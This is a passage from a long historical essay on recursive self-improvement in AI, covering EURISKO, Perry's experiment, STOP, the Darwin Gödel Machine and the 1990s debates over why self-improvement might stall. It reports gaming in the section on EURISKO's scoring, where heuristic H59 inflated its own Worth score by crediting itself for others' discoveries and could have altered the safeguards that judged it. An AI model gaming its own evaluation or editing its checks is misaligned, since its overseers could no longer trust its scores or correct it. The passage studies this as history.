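Lenat's remedy was to let the program explore heuristics too, using other heuristics. This was much harder than he expected. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat recalls that the results were terrible time after time. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, each written as a single block of Lisp code that was sometimes more than a page long. Changing such a block nearly always made the heuristic useless or worse. Over six years, Lenat split the blocks into many small labelled parts, such as one for the concepts that a heuristic creates and another for what it prints at the end. The average part shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce working heuristics. The EURISKO program also proposed new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

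In one edit the paper describes, EURISKO modified a heuristic called H12. H12 had often been useful, and EURISKO had another heuristic for generalising anything with a good record. It therefore copied H12 and changed an "and" to an "or" in the copy's quick test of whether the rule might apply. The copy passed this test much more often than the original but was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which forbids replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

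The changes were judged in three ways. First, EURISKO gave every concept and heuristic a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth, which depended on its record, including how much computer time it had wasted. Second, in some subjects, the changes could be tested in a simulation, such as a battle between two fleets. Third, after about every twelve hours of running time, Lenat read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked.

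### The Traveller fleets

In 1981 Lenat entered the national tournament for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron with a fleet that EURISKO had designed. In this war game, each player spends a trillion credits on futuristic warships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. Lenat manually entered 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that a fleet of about twenty giant ships was best, and most of the other players brought similar fleets.

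EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle against an earlier version, and compared the two designs to find a rule that would have favoured the winner. The first alterations were random, but EURISKO soon had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour, which limited the alterations it tried next. Accidents also led to rules. In one simulation, the losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat, so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO then made a rule to include one such ship in every fleet.

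The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent had 20 ships, and the first exchange of fire sank 15 of EURISKO's ships and five of the opponent's. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of very fast ships that had no armour.

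Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had exploited loopholes in the game's rules and learned little that would apply to real ships. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. EURISKO had come up with all the unusual designs, while he had caught faulty rules that would have wasted a great deal of time before the program corrected them.

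EURISKO did improve itself to some extent. The rules it learned from early battles made its later search more efficient, and some were still useful after the organisers changed the game. One general rule recommended a nearly extreme design in almost every case. In 1982 this rule quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, which had a key role in the new fleet. Lenat saw a stronger effect when he applied EURISKO to simulated biological evolution. The simulated animals hardly improved with random mutations, but they improved rapidly once heuristics guided the mutations.

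However, this feedback mostly stayed within one subject. A rule about armour helps to design fleets, but it does not help to find better heuristics for any subject. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and considered about a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat admitted that none was both powerful and specific to mathematics. He also estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. A program that spends more of its time improving its own methods therefore gets fewer results from the same computer.

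### Changes to its own code

EURISKO could also edit parts of its own program. In Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same structure, while the faster EQ tests only whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and tried swapping one for the other throughout its code. Most swaps from EQ to EQUAL achieved nothing, and most swaps in the other direction caused bugs, although a few were improvements. Lenat had written the code with some care, so few easy gains were left.

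Lenat had also stored EURISKO's control procedure, which determines what the program works on next, in a form the program could change. He wanted it to make meaningful changes to this procedure, but every attempt ended in bugs. He blamed the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Rewriting its own control procedure was the part of EURISKO's design closest to what Yudkowsky later meant by a seed AI.

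The program's scoring system caused a different problem. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, H59, quickly reached a Worth score of 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, they could also have changed any safeguard that Lenat added, so he eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Part of the code that judged changes therefore had to stay fixed, because otherwise a heuristic could gain more by changing its score than by doing useful work.

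### Why EURISKO stopped

In 1983 Lenat was looking forward to the next tournament and planned to concentrate on designing three-dimensional computer chips, where EURISKO had already found a compact new device that performs two logical operations at once. Four years later he was explaining what had "doomed" both AM and EURISKO. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, argues that the programs started out knowing too little. It compares them to a campfire that dies because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a larger blaze. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected the limit to be computing time and had hoped it would be the need for new ways of representing knowledge. Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) makes the same argument more simply. People learn most things at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little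 learns slowly, and even EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old does.

This explanation fits Good's and Yudkowsky's belief in feedback. If learning gets faster as knowledge grows, a program with enough knowledge should keep accelerating, and EURISKO may have started with too little. Lenat acted on this idea by leading Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter into a computer, by hand, the knowledge that people take for granted. He expected Cyc to learn mostly on its own from about 1994, and half-jokingly gave 1 September of that year as the answer to the question in his title.

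Lenat's explanation, that the programs lacked knowledge, also justified the project he was running when he gave it, and the evidence for it was indirect. Ken Haase, at MIT, partly rebuilt both programs and argued instead that discovery continues only if a program can build further concepts from its new ones. The heuristic that led AM from sets to numbers could recognise only a few patterns that Lenat had built in and could not reuse its own output, and AM applied it only once. On Haase's account, more knowledge would not have helped unless the program's discoveries had been in a form it could build on.

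Lenat's earlier work with Brown similarly traced AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Both explanations can be true, because a program may need a suitable representation as well as a large store of knowledge. Controlled experiments could have tested them separately, for example by giving the same program more knowledge without changing its representation. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Haase was kinder and thought Lenat's willingness to analyse his own program's problems was unusual for the field, though most of the evidence about EURISKO still comes from Lenat, who wrote it.

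### Perry's two copies

Mike Perry tested the loop more directly in his doctoral work, which dates from 1984. He hoped that a program which improved itself would grow exponentially more intelligent and change the world. Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, described the experiment after reading an article by Perry in the newsletter of Alcor, a cryonics organisation. Finney called the program's two copies the doctor and the patient:

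1. The doctor and the patient start out identical, with a stock of heuristics that Perry has written.
2. The doctor changes the patient's heuristics.
3. The patient works on a test problem for a fixed time, and the quality of its solution gives it a score. One problem was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.
4. The doctor uses the score to choose its next change.
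5. After a while, the improved patient overwrites the doctor, and the process starts again.

If the new doctor is better at finding improvements than the old one, each round should achieve more than the last. The improved doctor sometimes found a few more changes that helped the patient, but after two or three rounds it could find no more, and the process stopped.

Step 3 assumes that a patient that does better on the test will also be better at improving programs, an assumption that matters for every later system too. The test measures how well the patient finds short routes, but after the copying it has to find improvements to a program. Perry treated both as searches that the same heuristics could guide. This is plausible, but a change could also make the patient better at planning routes without making it a better doctor. The early stop could mean that the gains did not carry over, or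 that few gains were available.

The test problems and the set of possible changes stayed the same throughout. Perry had also made the first version deliberately simple, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a more capable program would do. Finney suspected a local optimum and rising complexity, but did not think the result refuted self-improvement in general. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the program was too limited, even compared with EURISKO. Perry hoped to resume the work on the far more powerful computers of the late 1990s.

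### Machines that design machines, literally

The programs described so far changed only software, but in 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University reported in Nature that a computer had designed working robots. Their program simulated robots made of bars and motors, each controlled by a simple network, and judged them by how far they could move. It kept the better ones, made random changes to them, and repeated this over hundreds of generations. A 3D printer then made some of the winning bodies in plastic, and people fitted the motors.

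This was literally machine design, but the robots did not improve the system that designed them. They could crawl across a surface, which is no help in designing robots. The evolutionary program, the simulator, the printer and the test were the same at the end as at the beginning. Good's argument needs the designer itself to improve, and better products do not ensure that.

### Language models take over the rewriting

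Lenat and Perry had to write every heuristic their programs started with. Large language models removed much of that work because they can already write plausible code and have absorbed a great deal of general knowledge from text. Lenat thought EURISKO lacked such knowledge.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program called an improver, which uses a language model to find better versions of a piece of code. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also work on itself:

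I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score for improvers. In each round, the previous improver receives its own code, the score to aim for and access to the model, and returns the next improver. The score measures how much an improver helps with ordinary programming tasks. The researchers reasoned that an improver that is good at improving other code is more likely to be good at improving its own, which is close to Perry's assumption about his patient. The improver made substantial progress less often when the researchers described the scoring method in English instead of showing the code for it.

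The language model L is the same in every round, and the results depended on how good it was. The average score rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. The loop needs a model whose suggestions are reliable enough to build on, because a bad change also damages the program that makes the next one. This recalls Minsky's condition that a self-improving program must be able to recognise an improvement.

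### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave this kind of program more to change and a better way to search. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The researchers replaced proof with testing. Their program is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the ordinary software that lets it read, write and run code. It began with just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then works as follows:

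1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with high scores have a better chance, as do those with few descendants, and no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. The chosen agent analyses the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when its score is lower than its parent's.

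Each run continued until it had produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that require changes to existing software, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long texts, and a procedure in which the model reviews proposed solutions. Testing was expensive, so each new agent first attempted only ten tasks, and the researchers tested the promising ones further.

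Two comparisons help to explain the gains. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to later agents could not lead to better modifications. In the second, there was no archive, so each new agent had to build on the most recent version. The full system outperformed both. The first comparison is among the most useful evidence about recursive self-improvement, because it distinguishes a program that improves from one whose improvements also make it better at improving. Perry's experiment had no such comparison. The second comparison suggests that keeping weaker versions is useful, since a feature that does not help immediately may make a later one possible.

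The researchers assumed that agents with higher coding scores are also better at modifying their own code. This is a more natural assumption than Perry's, since modifying an agent is itself a coding task, but the two skills can still differ. The assumption is weaker for Polyglot, because the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while modifying themselves but on o3-mini during the test. The researchers also used the same benchmark to choose agents and to measure their success, so some of the improvement could come from tricks that suit that benchmark. But the new features also helped with other models and on other tasks, so such tricks probably don't account for all of it.

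The agents could not change the language models, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. They rewrote the upper levels of Goertzel's stack but not the language models, which do most of the reasoning. The researchers note that such agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains a language model, but did not attempt this because training takes so much computing power.

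The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped because the researchers had planned for 80 new agents, not because it ran out of improvements, as Perry's program had. It is unclear from the final scores whether the gains would have continued. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains on this measure must eventually level off even if the agents keep getting better. To find evidence of acceleration, researchers would need to show that later agents produce larger or faster improvements than earlier ones, on a test where scores can still rise.

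### Related systems and successors

Other systems can change some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues left fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two that can modify their own procedure for making modifications: Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents, from 2026. The paper reports that these two systems achieved gains across several domains. Lenat wanted the same ability when he made EURISKO's control procedure editable, but his program could only introduce bugs into it.

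The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses an agent to build on. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, to favour agents whose descendants do well, whatever the agents' own scores. This addresses the weak point in both Perry's test and the Darwin Gödel Machine's, since an agent that is mediocre at ordinary tasks may still be good at producing better successors. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which improves its own tools while working on a problem instead of in separate rounds.

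None of this shows whether the gains level off. A system can do better in several domains because each round helped the next, or because the first few rounds found the most useful changes and the later ones added little. Telling which happened would require comparing the gains from each round, with the same computing power and language model throughout, because a higher final score could result from either.

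## What could make self-improvement stall?

Nobody in the late 1990s had round-by-round measurements of a self-improving program, so doubters argued from other things that improve, such as students, factories and economies, and from Mike Perry's small experiment. Many of their arguments come from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), a symposium on Vinge's essay with comments from thirteen of the 34 people Hanson invited. The doubters argued that a self-improving machine might use up the easy improvements, get stuck on a mediocre design, become too complicated to understand itself, or have to wait for slower processes in the outside world.

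### Easy improvements come first

Hanson's own comment began with a scenario he thought some readers had in mind. A single engineer works on making itself 1 per cent smarter. Being smarter speeds up all its mental work, and the next 1 per cent is always as hard as the last. Its intelligence would then reach infinity in a finite time, as computing speed did in Yudkowsky's sequence of shrinking intervals. Hanson rejected the assumption that the task stays equally hard, because an engineer that makes the easiest improvements first is left with harder ones.

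He gave four examples:

- Students get smarter as they learn, and they also learn how to learn. But schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and eventually more schooling adds little to what a person can produce.
- Factory workers get faster with practice, but their gains shrink over time, typically following a power law.
- Average IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, as people found better ways to think and teach. The rise was steady and did not accelerate.
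- Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. The engineers got smarter, and their design tasks got harder.

In the factory example, suppose that each doubling of a worker's total output cuts the time per unit by 20 per cent. The first unit takes 100 minutes, the second 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. A faster worker gains experience faster, which increases speed further. But each doubling of experience raises speed by only 25 per cent, so each doubling in speed takes longer than the one before. The worker's speed would run away only if each doubling of experience more than doubled it.

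In 1996, a member of the Extropians list claimed that nothing had ever used its own intelligence to improve that intelligence. Hanson answered that research does so whenever it improves education. In his 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that growth is social, since the whole world economy improves together, and that big, easy improvements are very rare. He asked why an isolated seed AI would find a long series of them.

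Yudkowsky replied that none of Hanson's examples is a system rewriting itself. This is true, and it explains why a seed AI's ability might rise much faster than a student's. But it does not explain why further improvements would not get harder. A program that rewrites itself will presumably also make the easy changes first, so the outcome depends on whether its ability rises faster than the difficulty of the remaining changes. Hanson's examples show difficulty rising, but mostly for improvers whose own ability changed little.

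Yudkowsky also read the historical evidence differently. He thought writing and the printing press had each sharply sped up progress. His list of big wins in AI included neural networks, which learn from examples. Peter McCluskey (1998) objected that research on them had started in the 1940s and it was still hard to prove they had helped. Neural networks now underlie the language models that rewrite their own scaffolding code, so Yudkowsky chose a good example. But they took about seventy years to produce major results, partly because they needed far more computing power than anyone had. That history looks more like Hanson's slow accumulation than a sudden win.

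### What Moore's law showed

Computer design was the closest anyone had to a real example of machines helping to improve machines. In posts that Hanson collected from the list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over what it showed. Hanson called the shrinking-interval argument the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth, but he asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, the doubling time of computer hardware should have fallen as the population grew, yet the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall. If it was only hardware researchers', he did not think the doubling time had followed their numbers either, although he asked whether anyone had figures. He doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

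Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback. He conceded that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He based his argument instead on nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. Hanson had already said that he could not assess claims about quality, because Yudkowsky had not explained how it would scale.

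Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the symposium, thought the loop was already running, since engineers use each chip to design a faster one. He doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 in two years, or perhaps at all, without their predecessors. He expected machines to take over more of the thinking, but wrote that he didn't see why the result would be explosive rather than merely exponential.

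The steady pace of Moore's law has two possible explanations. Hanson believed that better computers helped designers a lot, but that the designs got harder at the same rate. Yudkowsky later argued, about Intel's engineers, that better computers helped only a little because people still supplied the ideas. Machines that did all the designing would face the same rising difficulty if Hanson was right, but if Yudkowsky was right, we could infer little about them from the history of chips. Nobody in the exchange had data that could show which explanation was right.

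Finney suggested to Hanson another reason why fast processors had not yet sped up the economy, that computers still did only a small share of the world's thinking. He thought that once they had thousands or billions of times humanity's total brainpower, and comparable methods of solving problems, progress might speed up by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if total computing power set the pace and kept growing at its present rate, this would give a doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubled every two years would still grow far faster than any in history, so they disagreed partly about what counts as an explosion.

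In his symposium comment, Hanson argued that a faster or smarter thinker cuts the cost of some kinds of production once, which raises output once but does not make it grow faster afterwards. He still expected growth to speed up eventually. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes an economy with a familiar slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits how much they invest, and a fast mode, in which the only limit on investment is the world's wealth. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half. He and Yudkowsky resumed their disagreement in 2008.

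### Local optima that nobody can see

One of Finney's two explanations for why Perry's program stopped improving after two or three rounds was that its heuristics had left it stuck at a local optimum. An observer much cleverer than the program can see this. Finney described such programs as searching a tiny corner of the search space and missing strategies that would surely open up new possibilities. But he saw no way to recognise a local optimum in a mind equal to or greater than our own, since that would mean thinking of a solution beyond human creativity. He suspected that people are just as limited as Perry's "little Lisp programs". If so, a machine could stop improving, and neither it nor its makers could tell whether it had found the best design or only the best one within reach. Finney did not claim this was likely, and said he did not know how anyone could work out the chances.

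Yudkowsky replied that a program that could not notice it was stuck and think its way out probably could not understand its own design well enough to improve it at all. That is a sensible requirement for a seed AI, but noticing a problem is easier than solving it. Physicists have known for decades that quantum theory and general relativity conflict, but they have not yet found the theory that would replace both.

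Matt Gingell (1999), another list member, doubted there was a general solution. Any hill-climbing method can get stuck, depending on the shape of the space it is searching. Early neural networks called perceptrons avoid the problem, but only because they can do so little. A program can try to learn rules about where to look next, but learning those rules is probably another hill-climbing search that can also get stuck. Gingell suggested putting the rules into the same search as everything else, as if an organism carried a description of how it mutates and evolved that too. Lenat had tried something similar when he let EURISKO's heuristics rewrite one another.

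Gingell also asked why evolution had not got stuck. Robert Bradbury (1999) answered that it was "*very* stuck in many places". Evolution almost always adds to what is already there. Cells accumulate DNA because making more of it is easy and removing it safely is hard, and they depend on strange protein complexes to read their genes. But Bradbury added that evolution can get unstuck when organisms under severe stress start mutating much faster. Most of them die, but a few may prosper in a new form. Evolution still produced human intelligence, so a process can be stuck in many respects and make enormous progress in others.

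In a further reply, the writer, apparently Finney, pointed out that a provably optimal search method might be "infinitely slow". Suppose a program has 1,000 parts and can change each of them in one way. It can try all the single changes in 1,000 tests. If getting past the stall requires two changes at once, there are about 500,000 pairs to test, and if it requires four, there are about 41 billion combinations. A program that understands its own design can ignore nearly all of these, but otherwise it needs luck, which the writer recommended along with hard work.

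### When complexity grows faster than intelligence

Finney's other explanation was that Perry's program became harder to understand as it became smarter. He proposed a ratio called the intelligence gain:

intelligence gain = how much smarter a change makes the program ÷ how much more complicated it makes it

He borrowed the idea from physics, where an amplifier with a gain above 1 puts out a larger signal than it receives. If the only way to make a program X per cent smarter is to make it 2X per cent more complicated, the gain is 0.5, and improving the program gets harder faster than the program gets smarter. If a program becomes 50 per cent smarter and only 25 per cent more complicated, the gain is 2, and each improvement helps it make a bigger one.

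These differences compound quickly. A program that gets 10 per cent smarter and 20 per cent more complicated each round is about 2.6 times as smart after ten rounds, but 6.2 times as complicated. With Finney's more favourable figures, it would be about 58 times as smart and nine times as complicated.

Self-improvement can stall even if a program gets better in every round. In another example with invented numbers, the first round adds 10 points to a program's test score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The first four rounds add 18.75 points. All later rounds together add only another 1.25, so the total gain approaches 20 points, although the score would still be rising in the hundredth round.

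Finney saw no reason for the gain to stay constant as a program became more intelligent. A program might have a gain of 2 until it was well past human level, then reach a level where the gain was far below 1. Its improvement would stop, or continue so slowly that nobody would call the result a singularity.

His threshold of 1 depends on an unstated assumption that a program twice as complicated is twice as hard to improve. If every part can affect every other part, doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of possible interactions. Difficulty might then grow with the square of complexity, and the gain would have to exceed 2. If the program can improve one part without disturbing the rest, its total size matters much less, and a gain below 1 could be enough.

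Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that a seed AI would belong to the second kind. Joseph Sterlynne, another list member, had asked whether a mind of human complexity could perceive all of itself. "You don't modify your entire mind at once," Yudkowsky answered, explaining that you look at one section and change that. He thought most earlier AI programs could not do this because their central engine was a single simple algorithm with no parts to separate. EURISKO could, because its general heuristics could work on one specialised heuristic at a time, and he thought this was why it had run longer than any other program before becoming sterile.

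This answer works well for a mind whose parts can be changed separately, but less well for the interdependent processes in Yudkowsky's own 2002 paper. In ordinary software, too, a small repair in one place can cause a fault elsewhere.

Hanson had a different reason for not worrying about complexity. Groups of people already understand and manage systems that are too complex for any one member. Sullivan had heard, for example, that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A machine that had become too complicated to understand itself might likewise divide the work among many copies, though it would then have to coordinate them.

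Nobody can calculate Finney's gain for a real program without a unit of intelligence. Finney had raised this problem himself a year earlier, when he responded to Yudkowsky's picture of each machine designing a better one by asking, "But better at what?" He argued that the improvement would be meaningless if each machine were better only at designing the next. He thought IQ tests would probably be an adequate measure for the early stages.

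### Fast insects and slow experiments

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the symposium, expected a shortage of design methods, not computing power. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect in 1998, he wrote, and had a million times the memory and speed forty years later, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". To get anything cleverer, either slow human beings would have to invent better ways of designing minds or an automatic process would have to evolve them. He saw great promise in genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. But they have to test a great many designs, which takes too long for something like the control system of a spaceship and is too dangerous for a nuclear power plant.

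Chislenko distrusted trend-based forecasts in general. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to level off. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now plotting computer memory and speed. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the point about attention but thought computing was a special case because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

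Raw computing power has achieved more than Chislenko's insects suggest. Researchers have made neural networks far more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. But this progress also required better designs, most of which people invented.

In a comment quoted in *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Max More had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he did not see why they would then quickly become superintelligent. He noticed that most of Vinge's audiences had the opposite reaction, doubting human-level AI but easily accepting the step from there to superintelligence. More argued that the world already contains plenty of human-level intelligence, yet human cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it any higher. Running a human-level mind faster lets it do more work, but a community of people can also do more work by sharing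 it out. He thought speed alone would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

More accepted that a superintelligence should find it easier to create something even smarter, but he thought building the first one could take years, decades or even centuries. He also underrated an advantage an AI has over cognitive scientists. It can copy its own code, change one part and compare the two versions the same day, which scientists cannot do with a brain.

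He expected the rest of the world to slow progress even after superintelligence arrived. A very fast thinker still has to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything, it needs money, factories and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. A few superintelligences would therefore do little to speed up development overall, and many of them would produce "a Surge, not a Singularity".

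Simple arithmetic supports him to a point. A research project might last ten months, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. If the researcher thinks a thousand times faster, the nine months shrink to a few hours, but the project still takes just over a month, about a tenth of the original time. Thinking even faster would help little. A cleverer researcher might shorten the wait by needing fewer experiments or simulating some of them, which was the advantage Vinge expected from superhuman minds.

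Yudkowsky replied that the physical world could be fast too. He took the claim that very fast machinery was possible from Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology, and admitted to having only an amateur's grasp of the subject. From this he guessed that a singularity would follow between an hour and a year after his project produced an AI with superhuman scientific ability. Vinge also expected superhuman beings to have their own infrastructure soon, although he told More that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be "ever so much safer". Both answers depend on machines that did not exist at the time, and nobody has since built Drexler's general-purpose molecular factories.

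More's argument is weaker against a program that only rewrites its own code, because the program needs no factory or permission, just a test it can run on its own computer. But these tests can take a lot of computing time, as Lenat found with EURISKO's heuristics, and that can slow the program's progress even when the outside world doesn't.

### Can a better design remove the barriers?

Yudkowsky thought Finney was using grand hypotheses to explain the failure of a simple program. Perry's program had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to a limited range of problems and could make only a limited number of improvements. After making those, it might work faster but could not improve in any new way. Yudkowsky nicknamed the program Docpat, for doctor and patient, and pointed out three faults in it.

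One factor was **scalability**. Yudkowsky argued that when IBM's engineers gave their chess computer Deep Blue more speed, they also changed the kind of thought taking place, whereas more speed would only have given Docpat the same results sooner. If he was right, the faster computers on which Perry hoped to resume his work would not have taken the program past the point where it had stopped.

Another possible cause was **circularity**. In Docpat, and even in EURISKO, the thing being improved was too similar to the thing improving it, and both were too simple. In Yudkowsky's own design, Elisson, the whole intelligence would work on one specialised module at a time, and the module would operate quite differently from the whole. A year earlier he had told Hanson that a seed AI was special because it was "C" being optimised by "C". He evidently now thought this was not enough, and that C had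 to be rich enough for the whole to understand something about its parts that the parts could not.

The last was **generality**, because Docpat's heuristics applied to too few things. Yudkowsky believed that thinking about processes in general takes a lot of special-purpose code, because a mind needs many different intuitions before it can find a useful analogy for almost anything. People use the same sense of cause and similarity to do mathematics and to repair a car, and he wanted Elisson's modules to provide an equivalent.

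These are reasonable criticisms of Perry's program, and they suggest what to try next. They give much less reason to expect that a better program would keep going. Yudkowsky had not built Elisson, so he was guessing which features would make the difference. EURISKO had more of those features than Docpat and ran for longer, but it still stopped. In his symposium comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a singularity when Lenat ran EURISKO.

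In a reply that is apparently his, Finney accepted that the program could work on one module at a time but still expected barriers, possibly many. He argued that someone with an IQ of 50 could not make progress on improving their own program, and that a person of ordinary intelligence might not know how to turn a human-level AI into a superhuman one. He added that no one could tell in advance whether an AI twice as intelligent as a person would see how to make one three times as intelligent. He called the belief that self-improvement can lead to a vastly powerful AI "an article of faith unsupported by facts".

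The barrier at the bottom is real, and the self-rewriting improver of 2023 hit it when running on the weaker of its two language models. Barriers higher up are as speculative as the explosion itself. Nobody knows how they are spaced, so a program's success in passing one is weak evidence that it will pass the next. An explosion requires a clear path at every level up to the superhuman, so one serious barrier could be enough to prove the sceptics right. But they must also assume that people could not help the program past that barrier, and Yudkowsky had always expected people to step in at the bottlenecks.

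### Vinge's age of failed dreams

Vinge thought more about how the singularity might fail to happen than most of his critics did. Hanson's symposium comment quotes him as expecting that, without superintelligence, there would be an "end of progress" in which programs "would never get beyond a certain level of complexity". On 16 September 1998, Vinge sent the Extropians list a ranking of the outcomes he thought most likely. He put a very fast takeoff first and no singularity second, ahead of any gentler route to superhuman intelligence. In the second outcome, people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.

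In his symposium replies, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that machines would never reach human level. The analyst cites "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If hardware ten times as powerful adds one unit of effectiveness, hardware a million times as powerful adds only six. In this future, every attempt to build a very large system collapses, and the Year 2000 bug, which was still to come when Vinge wrote, is remembered as the first famous example. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

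Vinge (2007), in the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a scenario he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Software projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise it. Automation makes the failures larger. Human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point. Customers then stop asking for faster hardware that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails even though there may be no physical barrier in sight, and the research behind new chips eventually stagnates. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving, which leaves people with very large databases and no software that can make good use of them.

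This stall comes earlier than the ones that worried Finney and More, because the machines never reach human level. Each step follows from software failing to keep up, and none requires a law of diminishing returns in physics or in the design of minds. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely near-term outcome, barring a catastrophe, and he described the alternative partly so that people would know what to watch for.

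Vinge's most useful sign was how programmers build their largest systems. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept engineering those systems deterministically. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as they would describe animals. Developers now train the strongest AI systems on examples instead of writing out their rules, and then run experiments to find out what they have made. By Vinge's test, this counts against the age of failed dreams, but it doesn't show how far such systems can improve themselves.

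## Could self-improvement settle on a poor design and keep it?

A machine could avoid every stall that Finney and More worried about and still get locked into something poor. This might be a technical design, such as an operating system that is too expensive to replace, or the test the machine uses to judge improvements, which would lead it to select the wrong changes. The values that guide a whole civilisation might also be locked in. Good engineers can replace a bad design once they notice it, but a bad test is harder to escape because they rely on that test to notice problems.

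### Lanier's brittle software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought that software was already locked into its existing designs. His *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) argued that people who expected a singularity had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Hardware was improving exponentially, he argued, but this had not led programmers to write much better software. Somebody would have to write the first program capable of designing its own successor, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could.

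He blamed what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", meaning that a small mismatch between two programs can stop both. Programmers therefore have to match the exact behaviour of existing software, including its faults, and each program they write this way becomes another reason not to change the old one. As a system grows, old code makes up more of it, and programmers spend more time reconciling pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. Planning ahead would make the next programmer's work easier, but few do it because it is slow and expensive.

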